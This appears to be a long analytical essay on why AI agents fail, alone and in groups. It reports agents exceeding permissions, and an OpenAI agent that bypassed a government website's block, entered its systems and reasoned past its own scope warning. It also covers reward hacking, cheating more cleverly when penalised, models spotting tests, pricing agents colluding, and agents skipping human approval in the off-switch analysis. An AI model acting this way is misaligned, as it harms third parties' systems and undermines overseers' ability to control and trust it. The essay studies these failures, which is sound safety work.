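It isn't clear that Kiro lacked technical ability. Rebuilding an environment from scratch is a normal way to clear a persistent fault, and it can work well when nobody is using the system. Kiro may have been able to fix the bug but failed to account for the harm from 13 hours of downtime, like Domingos's car that reaches the airport on time regardless of the consequences.

In both the Replit and Amazon cases, tighter permissions would certainly have prevented the damage, while a better model would only have made it less likely. But restricting an agent prevents damage whatever is wrong with it, so this comparison doesn't show that autonomy was the real cause, even if it can look like it in hindsight.

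### Harms that require a competent agent

Some harms would not have happened with a less capable model. In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent an ordinary research question about Australia's public spending on medicines. A government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent got around the restrictions, entered the system behind the website and wrote files to an internal server.

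The Australian government has said that the agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, but the government has found no sign that the agent reached personal records. OpenAI told ITPro that its models "took actions we did not intend" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*).

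A weaker agent would probably have reported after the refusal that it couldn't find the figure, which is what this agent should have done. The harm here required the ability to get past an obstacle. As in Bostrom's argument, the agent didn't need a grand ambition to do harm, because trying to answer a question was enough.

The breach also required autonomy. OpenAI had connected the agent to the live internet, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop it. The breach took place on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. The 54 days before discovery matter most in explaining the cause, because an agent that nobody observes for that long is highly autonomous whatever its official settings. The 30-day delay in notifying the government explains much of its anger but played no part in the breach.

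A week before the Medicare case became public, OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of agents misbehaving, and in July it had admitted that agents in a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the kinds of failure the company now tests for, including bypassing explicit denials, attacking systems outside the task, concealing obstacles from users, exceeding permissions and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. A weak agent can exceed its permissions by accident, as Replit's did, but breaking into a protected system or hiding a problem convincingly takes skill.

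Skill alone doesn't explain why an agent would do these things. It might have misunderstood what it was allowed to do, or it might have understood and carried on. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, makes this distinction in its chart of incidents, which places each one by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), quotes an OpenAI agent's written reasoning that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". The agent then reasoned that it should continue anyway, because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour, but this text is hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding of the task's scope.

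Acemoglu blames such incidents on how companies train models, not on models being too advanced. In his view, training models to score well on narrow measures, such as how many tasks they complete, teaches them to cheat, hide problems and be overconfident. He recommends simpler measures and specialised applications. The training problem he describes corresponds to the part of bias that Hägele and colleagues trace to a gap between what training rewards and what developers want.

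The diagnosis is plausible, but capability is still part of the explanation. A model trained to pursue its task too hard will break in past a login page only if it is capable enough to do so. A less capable model with the same training will fail at the task and do no further harm.

### How often capable agents overstep

For most of these cases, nobody has published how many similar runs went well. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, are an exception. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

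That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. The model did not overstep in most runs, so a single test run would most likely have shown no problem.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for similar events in roughly 481 million of the company's own transcripts, which found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The 481 million is the wrong denominator for comparing this result with the 9 in 43, because most of the scanned transcripts came from work in which the model had no reason or no opportunity to break into anything. A useful rate would count only the runs in which the model could have overstepped and had something to gain by it.

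The four incidents also differ from AISI's in what the model had been told. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Correct information might have stopped Claude, as in the experiment by Ying and colleagues, and a correct configuration would have stopped it too.

According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later retreated from that position. In the letter, Anthropic treated one necessary cause as if it ruled out another, as Amazon did in its statement about Kiro.

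A tester could separate the causes by repeating AISI's exercise with an older, weaker model and the same internet access. If the weaker model tried to leave the simulated network just as often but failed, greater capability would explain the damage but not why the newer model tried to leave. If the weaker model rarely tried, the newer model's ability or training would explain why it was more willing to do so.

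### A safety argument that relies on limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the dangers its models pose, including catastrophic harm from misaligned models. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

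METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well.

Some made-up numbers show why the reason matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a model has a harmful goal, that it is able to pursue the goal unnoticed, and that the remaining safeguards then fail:

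risk = chance of a harmful goal × chance it can act unnoticed × chance safeguards fail

With chances of 10%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%. It is low almost entirely because the model has only a 1% chance of being able to act unnoticed. If that chance rises to 40% in a later model and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2%, 40 times as high. Even if better training halves the chance of a harmful goal, the risk is still 1%. A company whose safety argument relies on limited ability therefore has to replace that part of the argument before its models become too capable.

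Jurkovic and colleagues doubted that Anthropic had the replacement ready. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review, which its authors describe as relatively lightweight, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's own account can find weak steps in the argument, but they are unlikely to find an incident that the company missed.

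METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this danger.

The margin of safety may shrink quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) A margin that would have lasted a year would last about six months at twice the speed, and between four and nine months across METR's range.

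Tests for misalignment also become harder to interpret as models become more capable. OpenAI reports that more capable models are better at spotting the inconsistencies that give away an artificial test, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may seem artificial to the next. Tests can overstate good behaviour if models behave well only when they notice a test, but they can also understate it. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether good scores on alignment tests reflect good behaviour or training to do well on those tests.

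### Do more capable models follow intentions better?

The made-up calculation assumed that the chance of a harmful goal stayed the same or halved as ability rose. An optimist can reply that this chance might fall much faster, because a more capable model better understands what people want. If so, greater ability would itself protect against harm.

Some evidence supports the reply. The strongest models broke the customer-service rules least often, and Tang and colleagues found that developers objected to their coding agents less often per message as the agents improved. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's own tests of the model, a predecessor of Mythos 5, showed it still took overeager or mistaken actions, but less often than any model before it.

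Most of this evidence concerns everyday work with stated rules. Capability was a poor predictor of whether agents left irrelevant instructions alone in tests by Mavali and colleagues. The reply also assumes that a model that understands its limits will stay within them, but the OpenAI agent recognised that its action was out of scope and took it anyway. Better understanding should reduce the misreadings that Liu and colleagues found in coding tasks, but it does not protect against a model that can identify what the user wants and has learned to put its score first.

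Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, is more pessimistic about that training. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) argues that current methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. A fall in observed misbehaviour could therefore mean either that models have improved or that they have become harder to catch.

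Developers could test the two readings by checking old records with a new detection method that played no part in training. Fewer violations by newer models in comparable situations would support the optimistic reading, while many violations that earlier checks missed would support Christiano's. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of old records weeks after the event, so at least some serious violations escape the first round of checks.

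Even when a model behaves better, total harm can stay the same or increase. thezvi reports that Anthropic thinks Claude Mythos may be both its best-aligned model so far and the one whose failures are most dangerous, because people give a more capable model harder work and watch it less. If a new model oversteps a tenth as often per task, but its users give it ten times as many unsupervised tasks, it will overstep as often as the old one did and could do more damage each time.

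## How can a group fail when each member works as intended?

A group of agents can fail even if every member does its own task well and stays within its limits. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, a study of people who delegate to machines, distinguishes problems of control from problems of cooperation. In a control problem, an agent fails to act on its user's preferences, as Replit's agent did when it ignored the freeze. A cooperation problem occurs when agents work badly together, which can happen even if each one serves its user faithfully.

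### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to align their actions. The researchers demonstrated this with two copies of GPT-3.5 that they had trained to drive. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the US, and the other to the left, as in India. Either rule works well if everyone on the road follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training.

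Conflict, in this sense, covers every case in which agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none, even if no agent is hostile. Suppose several agents fish the same lake for different owners. Each owner gains from a bigger catch, and once one agent takes more than its share, the others have a reason to do the same before the fish run out. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that tested 15 language models on managing shared resources like this lake, even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

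Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually because it harms a third party. Pricing software can learn that matching a rival's high price earns more than undercutting it. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and it raised their margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Customers had reason to consider this a failure, although the stations' owners did not.

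Hammond and colleagues say the work most similar to theirs is a 2019 paper by Manheim. Manheim explained multi-agent failures as over-optimisation, in which a system relies so heavily on an imperfect model of the world that it stops behaving as people intended, for example when conditions change. Hammond and colleagues think this explains some causes well, but not all.

They list seven risk factors for these failures, three of which are relevant to the experiments below. The first is information asymmetry, where one agent knows something that another doesn't. The second is network effects, where a group's make-up or the links between its members affect how the whole group behaves. This includes the risk that agents built on the same few models will share the same faults. The third is destabilising dynamics, where agents keep reacting to one another, as the two bookshops' pricing programs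 did.

### Many agents, one mistake

Suppose eleven agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least six agents are wrong together. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 11

which comes to about 1.2%. If all eleven agents make exactly the same mistakes, the majority is wrong whenever any one of them is, which is 20% of the time. No agent has become less accurate. On average 2.2 of the eleven are wrong in either case, but now their errors coincide.

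Real groups probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose one question in ten misleads every agent, and on the rest each agent errs independently one time in nine, so that its overall error rate is still 20%:

| Errors | Each agent is wrong | The majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 1.2% |
| Half shared | 20% | 10% |
| Identical | 20% | 20% |

Adding agents can't bring the half-shared group's error below 10%, just as averaging more answers from one model couldn't remove its bias in the experiments by Hägele and colleagues.

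A group of identical agents is still no worse than one of its members. The danger is that people rely on a safeguard that doesn't exist. Someone who assumes the agents' errors are independent will expect one wrong decision in 86, when the actual rate is one in five.

Similar agents can do worse as a group than alone when the harm depends on how many of them act at once. Suppose 100 agents share a server that can handle 40 requests a second, and each agent sends a request in 20% of seconds. If they decide independently when to send, they will overload the server less than once in 100,000 seconds. If they all follow the same rule about when to send, all 100 requests arrive in the same second and overload the server one second in every five.

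Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how alike agents can be. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game together at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and gave it the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The name is sensible, and a developer working alone could use it without trouble.

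In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Asking that often helps a single agent get a slot as soon as one opens. But when every agent does it, the requests become the problem, and each agent may conclude that it needs to ask even more often.

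The 117 shows a striking failure, but Anthropic gives no figure for how many jobs a single agent or a better-organised group would have completed, so we can't tell how much of the failure was due to interaction. The agents were also more alike than most agents in real use would be. Anthropic expects agents with different histories, and from different developers, to vary more, but still to resemble one another more than people do.

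### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a pricing game, where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until their prices are close to the wholesale price.

With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used the public price board to match one another's prices to the penny.

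A made-up case shows why a public price list can be enough for sellers to keep prices high. Three sellers pay £10 for an item, charge £14 and share 300 customers equally, so each earns £400 a round. A seller that cuts its price to £13 wins all 300 customers and earns £900. If the others then match the cut, each seller earns £300 a round from then on. The cut gains £500 once and loses £100 in every later round, so it loses money overall if more than five rounds follow. An agent can work this out from past prices without exchanging messages.

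Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers in a competitive market also end up charging the same price. A price well above the wholesale cost would be evidence of collusion, but Anthropic doesn't report how high prices were in the runs without a private channel. Comparing the group with a single agent wouldn't help, because a single seller would be a monopoly and could also charge a high price. A better test would be to hide the price board and see whether prices fall.

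### One agent for everyone or one agent each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) directly compares a group of agents with a single agent. The researchers, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, tested five frontier models in 77 scenarios where several people want something from one limited resource. In some runs a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In others each person had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The researchers chose requests that a frontier model could handle, so that failures would come from poor coordination rather than hard tasks.

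In one scenario, four researchers have queued 92 computing jobs for the night. The jobs need 288 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), but the shared budget is 100 million. One researcher needs results for a Monday decision about a product launch, while another says Friday would be fine. Agents can see all the jobs and cancel or shrink any of them. A good plan runs the important jobs and postpones others.

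These are the results for two Claude models in three of the four settings:

| What the agents share | Measure of success | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| A queue for merging software fixes before a release | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
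| A fully booked clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. Similarly, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models together did worse at coding than one alone.

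Teams usually did much worse when their agents couldn't send messages. In the computing budget scenario, silent teams scored only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, however, silent teams did at least as well as talking ones with four of the five models. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded 81.0% of the time and talking teams 69.5%. The clinic's agents could still read shared patient notes, and may have got most of the information they needed from them.

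### How the teams failed

In the computing budget scenarios, many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. For GPT-5.6-sol the share fell from 82% to 25%. Jobs started automatically, so when an agent did nothing, its user's unimportant jobs kept using the budget. Paliskara and colleagues found that lower scores in larger teams were correlated with less participation, later first actions and, most strongly, more tokens spent on jobs that never finished. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole decline.

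Other agents did too much, killing or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and zero for Opus 5 agents. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Total value can therefore be a misleading measure of how well a group works, because a user whose job was killed might reasonably consider a high-scoring run a failure.

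The personal assistants often acted before they had read their messages. In 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order, the agent that placed it had been sent the user's request. But the request had reached the text the agent was working from in only 47% to 67% of those runs. Groups honoured the request in 56% to 68% of runs when that text included it, and in 19% to 36% when it did not.

Agents at the clinic often failed to act on available information. Many Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients for a later day to avoid displacing a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer a waitlist place or advice instead of an appointment. For some urgent patients, the details arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed these patients, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases.

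Some of this is misbehaviour by individual agents. In more than half of the personal-assistant runs with Claude models, an agent made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. A Claude model judged whether claims were supported, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. They also did not show that these claims caused the worse results.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents deliberated together. Isolated first mistakes mattered less than failures to repair them, verify answers and reach agreement. This supports the view that groups often fail at a stage that a lone agent doesn't go through. However, a count of failed runs can't show whether successful groups had the same problems and overcame them.

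### Which fixes worked

The fix depended on the setting. In the computing-budget setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and either controlled all the jobs or advised the other agents. This raised scores at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When they also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams with four and eight users did better than the coordinator.

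In the hardest merge-queue scenario, adding a lead with no further guidance lowered the team's score from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. A ranking of the fixes by importance helped most. Teams that had a lead, the ranking and an instruction to drop the last fix averaged 97% across the three merge-queue scenarios with both models, though the researchers ran each scenario only five times.

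At the clinic, three instructions were enough to raise success to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The instructions were to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information about them even if it came from another caller, and finish the booking before ending the call.

Paliskara and colleagues reran scenarios in which teams of personal assistants had failed. With no changes, Opus 5 teams succeeded on the second try in 45.5% of cases and Sonnet 5 teams in 30.3%. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rates to 73.1% for Opus 5 and 62.3% for Sonnet 5. The unchanged reruns are an important control, because without them the block would seem to account for the full 73.1% rather than about 28 points of it.

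The improved clinic teams beat coordinators that had not received the new instructions, so these results don't show that a well-run team is better than a well-run coordinator. The lead agents were told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinators were told only to "do your best for everyone".

### What else changed besides the number of agents

Replacing a team with a coordinator is a version of the single-agent test, but the coordinator starts with every user's request, while each agent in a team starts with only one. This gives the coordinator the kind of advantage that Tran and Kiela's theorem describes.

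The clinic experiment gives some idea of how much the distribution of information matters. In half of the scenarios, each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. In the other half, the facts arrived over two to five calls, sometimes from relatives with agents of their own. Subtracting each team's success rate from the coordinator's gives these gaps:

| Model | Coordinator's lead when facts are scattered | Coordinator's lead when facts arrive together |
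|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 35.7 points | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 25.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 14.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Opus 5 | 14.4 points | 12.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-max | 8.4 points | 9.6 points |

For the two GPT models and Sonnet 5, most of the gap disappears when one agent has all the facts about a patient, so scattered information is a good explanation of those teams' failures. It explains little of the gap for Opus 5 and none for Qwen3.8-max.

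The agents' instructions differ too. An agent with one user has a reason to protect that user's jobs, while the coordinator has to weigh everyone's. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the merge queue both the coordinator and the team agents were told to merge the most valuable set of fixes, and the teams still did worse.

The coordinator did better than the talking teams while using less computation on average, so more computation doesn't explain its advantage. Talking teams of Opus 5 agents use about 3.4 billion tokens to run the 74 scenarios outside the merge queue once. All the arrangements together use about 5.4 billion, which leaves at most 2 billion for the coordinator.

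A lower total isn't always a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, either. If a team splits the budget evenly and an important job goes unfinished, another plan might have produced more value overall but left some users worse off, so the disagreement is about fairness. Tokens spent on jobs that never finish are a clearer case of conflict, because the team could have given them to someone else without leaving anyone worse off.

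The comparison is most useful for deciding whether several people should share one agent, since giving them separate agents would in practice divide their information and loyalties. It is less useful for isolating the effect of the number of agents. Kim and colleagues' study, since published in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), came closer to isolating that effect by keeping other conditions more alike. But its agents worked on one shared task, so it can't show what happens when agents serve different people.

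### A group preference that no member has at first

A simpler experiment shows how a group can acquire a property that its members seem to lack. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a naming game played by agents in groups of 24. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent had a memory of its last five rounds. The agents received no indication that they belonged to a larger group, and the order of the list changed every time.

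With all four models tested, groups of agents settled on a single letter, most within about 15 rounds. Some letters won much more often than others, though each should have won about equally often if the agents had no preference. When there were only two letters to choose from, agents with no memory of earlier rounds showed no significant preference for either, yet groups still favoured one.

Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents responded to their memories. An agent that matched its partner in the first round almost always kept its letter, and one that failed to match almost always switched. By the third round, agents no longer treated the two letters alike. When the letters were M and Q, for example, an agent chose M 85% of the time after a particular pair of failed rounds, but chose Q only 45% of the time after the same two rounds with the letters swapped. Agents therefore matched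 on M more often, which gave more of them a reason to use it.

The agents may have had a preference in the first round that was too small to be statistically significant, and a group could amplify it. The difference in the third round is stronger evidence, because a test of agents without memories can't detect it. A tester could find it by giving a single agent various histories, but would have to know which ones to try, and those depend on what the other agents do.

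Critics have attributed the results to data leakage, meaning that the models might be repeating something from their training data. Ashery and colleagues argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM Behaviors Are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage"* (2025) that this overlooks how the group's behaviour develops, including its bias and the ability of a small committed minority to overturn a convention. A model trained on text about naming games might well have learned that groups converge on a name, but this wouldn't explain why they favour M over Q.

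### Agents that accept correction only when alone

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves a similar result for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In the paper's model, an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person's approval. The person usually approves good actions and rejects bad ones but sometimes errs. Waiting can prevent a harmful action, but the person may also reject a useful one.

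Suppose the agent expects its action to be worth μ, with a standard deviation of σ, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve. If β measures how error-prone the person is, waiting is at least as good as the other two options when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent therefore waits if it is unsure enough about the action and trusts the person enough.

An invented example shows how this can fail with two agents. Each is about to update half of a hospital's booking software. Each update is worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and β is 1, so the threshold is 2. Either agent would therefore wait for approval if the other were switched off. But if both updates go ahead, the two halves match, which adds 3. An agent that expects the other to act values its own update at 4, which is above the threshold, so it acts without waiting. The other agent reasons the same way, and neither can do better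 by changing its choice alone.

Both agents have the same goal as the person, but they skip approval because a mistaken refusal would now lose too much value. Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents that are corrigible alone stay corrigible together if the value of their joint action is the sum of the values of its parts, but that this guarantee can fail when the actions affect each other's value. The proof concerns idealised agents that calculate expected values, so it shows that testing each agent separately isn't enough in principle, but it doesn't show that today's language models behave this way.

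Some evidence suggests that groups of language models behave less ethically than individual models. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog summarises experiments in which Shen and colleagues compared single agents with "AI organizations", groups of agents that work toward a common goal. In a simulated consultancy and software team, the organisations found solutions that were more effective but less ethical than those of single agents. Unlike the groups that failed in *Worse Together*, these groups were better at their assigned work. The result alone doesn't show whether dividing up the work hid the ethical problems from the agents or gave the group more chances to find a profitable but unethical plan.

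### Does "emergent" just mean badly designed?

A sceptic could say that most of these failures come from ordinary design faults. The job queue had no limit on requests, and the ordering system let an agent place an order without reading its messages. On this view, calling the results emergent makes them sound mysterious and understates the designer's responsibility.

Some definitions of emergent behaviour are open to this complaint. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines it as behaviour that arises through interaction and that nobody can deduce or explain from the single components. That definition is too strong for the job queue, because anyone who knows how often each agent sends requests and how many the system can handle could predict the overload by multiplication. The overload is emergent only in the weak sense that tests of one agent at a time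 miss it.

In that sense, a failure can be both emergent and the result of bad design. The missing limit on requests and the number of agents sending them both caused the overload, because changing either would probably have prevented it. The design may also be faulty only when several agents use it. A queue without a limit can serve one agent well, so an engineer who tests it with one agent has no reason to add a limit.

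The sceptic's explanation is most useful when the sceptic names a specific change and predicts that it will reduce failures with the same models and the same number of agents. The block on unread messages passed this test. But a lead agent helped with the computing budget, made results worse in the hardest merge queue and did almost nothing for the personal assistants. "Better design" therefore needs to be specific and tested on the group. Otherwise, like "too little intelligence", it can be used to explain any failure after the event.

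The outcome of the naming game is harder to blame on a design fault. The rules treated every letter alike, the list order was random, and the agents did what the game rewarded. Someone could still fault the models for responding unevenly to their memories, but that unevenness affects which letter wins only when agents build up those memories by playing with one another.

Paliskara and colleagues point out that shared workspaces often arise without anyone planning them, as people bring their own agents to the same codebase or calendar. Nobody may then have the authority to impose a lead agent or common instructions.

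## Do more capable agents make a group fail less?

People who can't set common rules for a shared codebase or calendar can still upgrade the agents they bring to it. Such upgrades apply the upgrade test to a whole group, and the capability and interaction explanations predict different results. Researchers have compared weaker and stronger models in several kinds of group, and whether stronger models help depends on the kind of failure.

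### Seven small models and one scarce resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) makes the boldest claim for the interaction side. In its experiment, seven agents competed for a resource that could serve only C of them at a time, like electric cars sharing a few charging points. In each round, every agent either seeks access or holds back. If no more than C agents seek access, they score +1 and the others score −1. If more than C seek access, the system overloads, and they score −1 while the others score +1.

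The agents don't know C or how many competitors they have. Each runs on a small language model, which receives a list of how many agents sought access in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4", and predicts the next number. A separate program then adds up the probabilities that the model gives to the numbers from 0 to C. This sum, p_LLM, is the model's forecast of the chance that the system won't overload. The agent seeks access with probability

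p_eff = p × p_LLM + (1 − p) × (1 − p_LLM)

where p is the agent's disposition, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the forecast is 40%. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and seeks access 40% of the time. One with p = 0 does the opposite and seeks access 60% of the time, and one with p = 0.5 ignores the forecast and does so half the time.

Johnson compared five set-ups:

| Set-up | Models | Dispositions change with experience | Agents form groups |
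|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Identical | No | No |
| Identical learners | Identical | Yes | No |
| Mixed models | Different | No | No |
| Mixed learners | Different | Yes | No |
| Mixed learners in groups | Different | Yes | Yes |

Johnson ran each of the three set-ups with different models 20 times at each capacity from 1 to 6, with 500 rounds per run, and calculated the results for the other two set-ups mathematically. When the resource had room for fewer than half the agents, the baseline overloaded it least and the identical learners overloaded it most. When it had room for clearly more than half, the mixed learners almost never overloaded it, with or without groups. The curves crossed where capacity was about half the number of agents, and this held with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars should run identical cheap software if they share two charging points,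 and different models that learn if they share five.

### A baseline with the capacity built in

In the baseline, each agent seeks access with probability C/N, independently of the others. With seven agents and a capacity of 2, the chance of an overload is

1 − [(5/7)⁷ + 7 × (2/7) × (5/7)⁶ + 21 × (2/7)² × (5/7)⁵]

or about 32%. The three terms in the brackets are the chances that no agent, one agent or two agents seek access.

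This baseline has a large advantage when the resource is scarce, because Johnson used the capacity and the number of agents to set each agent's chance of seeking access, so on average C agents seek it. The mixed learners have no such target. Their dispositions start evenly spread between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. If all seven models made the same forecast, the average chance of seeking access would be 0.5 × p_LLM + 0.5 × (1 − p_LLM), which is always 0.5. About half the agents would seek access whether the resource had room for one or for six.

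Seven coins would behave in much the same way. The table compares the baseline with seven agents that each flip a fair coin and ignore the capacity:

| Capacity | Overloads in the baseline | Overloads with coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Coin-flipping agents overload the system more often than the baseline up to a capacity of 3 and less often from 4 upward. With any number of agents, the crossover comes at C/N = 0.5, because the baseline's probability of C/N then equals that of a coin flip. Coin-flipping agents don't learn or form groups, so the crossover is weak evidence about the effects of sophistication. At a capacity of 1, Johnson's mixed learners in groups overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for coin-flipping agents.

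The charging example has the same weakness. The cheap software would need both the number of cars, seven, and the number of charging points they share, two, but the agents in the experiment are given neither. A city that can supply both numbers could also give them to more capable agents.

Johnson's comparison of mixed learners with and without groups is more informative, because the two set-ups differ only in whether agents form groups. Without groups, all seven agents can move together, which makes demand swing widely. With groups, the agents usually split into two opposing blocs of three and one loner, which keeps demand near three or four. Groups reduced overloads when the resource was scarce, by 11.9 percentage points in one comparison, but made them slightly more common when it was plentiful. Overloads here depend on how many agents act alike at the same moment, as they did when 100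 agents following the same rule overloaded a server.

Johnson also reports that some agents benefit from the collective failure. At a capacity of 1, agents that followed their forecasts and belonged to groups won 84.2% of rounds. But the payoff rule counts not seeking access to an overloaded resource as a win, so an agent that never sought access would have won 91.5% of rounds.

None of the five set-ups varies intelligence in the usual sense. The models have between 124 million and 410 million parameters, while the smaller model in Han's experiments had 8 billion. The models in the five set-ups continue a list of numbers without any information about the game, and learning changes only the agent's disposition. Separate code forms the groups. Johnson replies that a car or an infusion pump without a reliable connection can run only models about as small as these. That is a fair defence of the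 experiment as a study of small devices, but it doesn't support a general claim about increasing intelligence.

### The same game with commercial models

Johnson bases that general claim on a companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), in which commercial models played the game knowing the number of agents, the capacity and the payoff rule. With four agents and a capacity of 2, a group of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. A group of smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8%. Agents that each sought access at random with probability C/N would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

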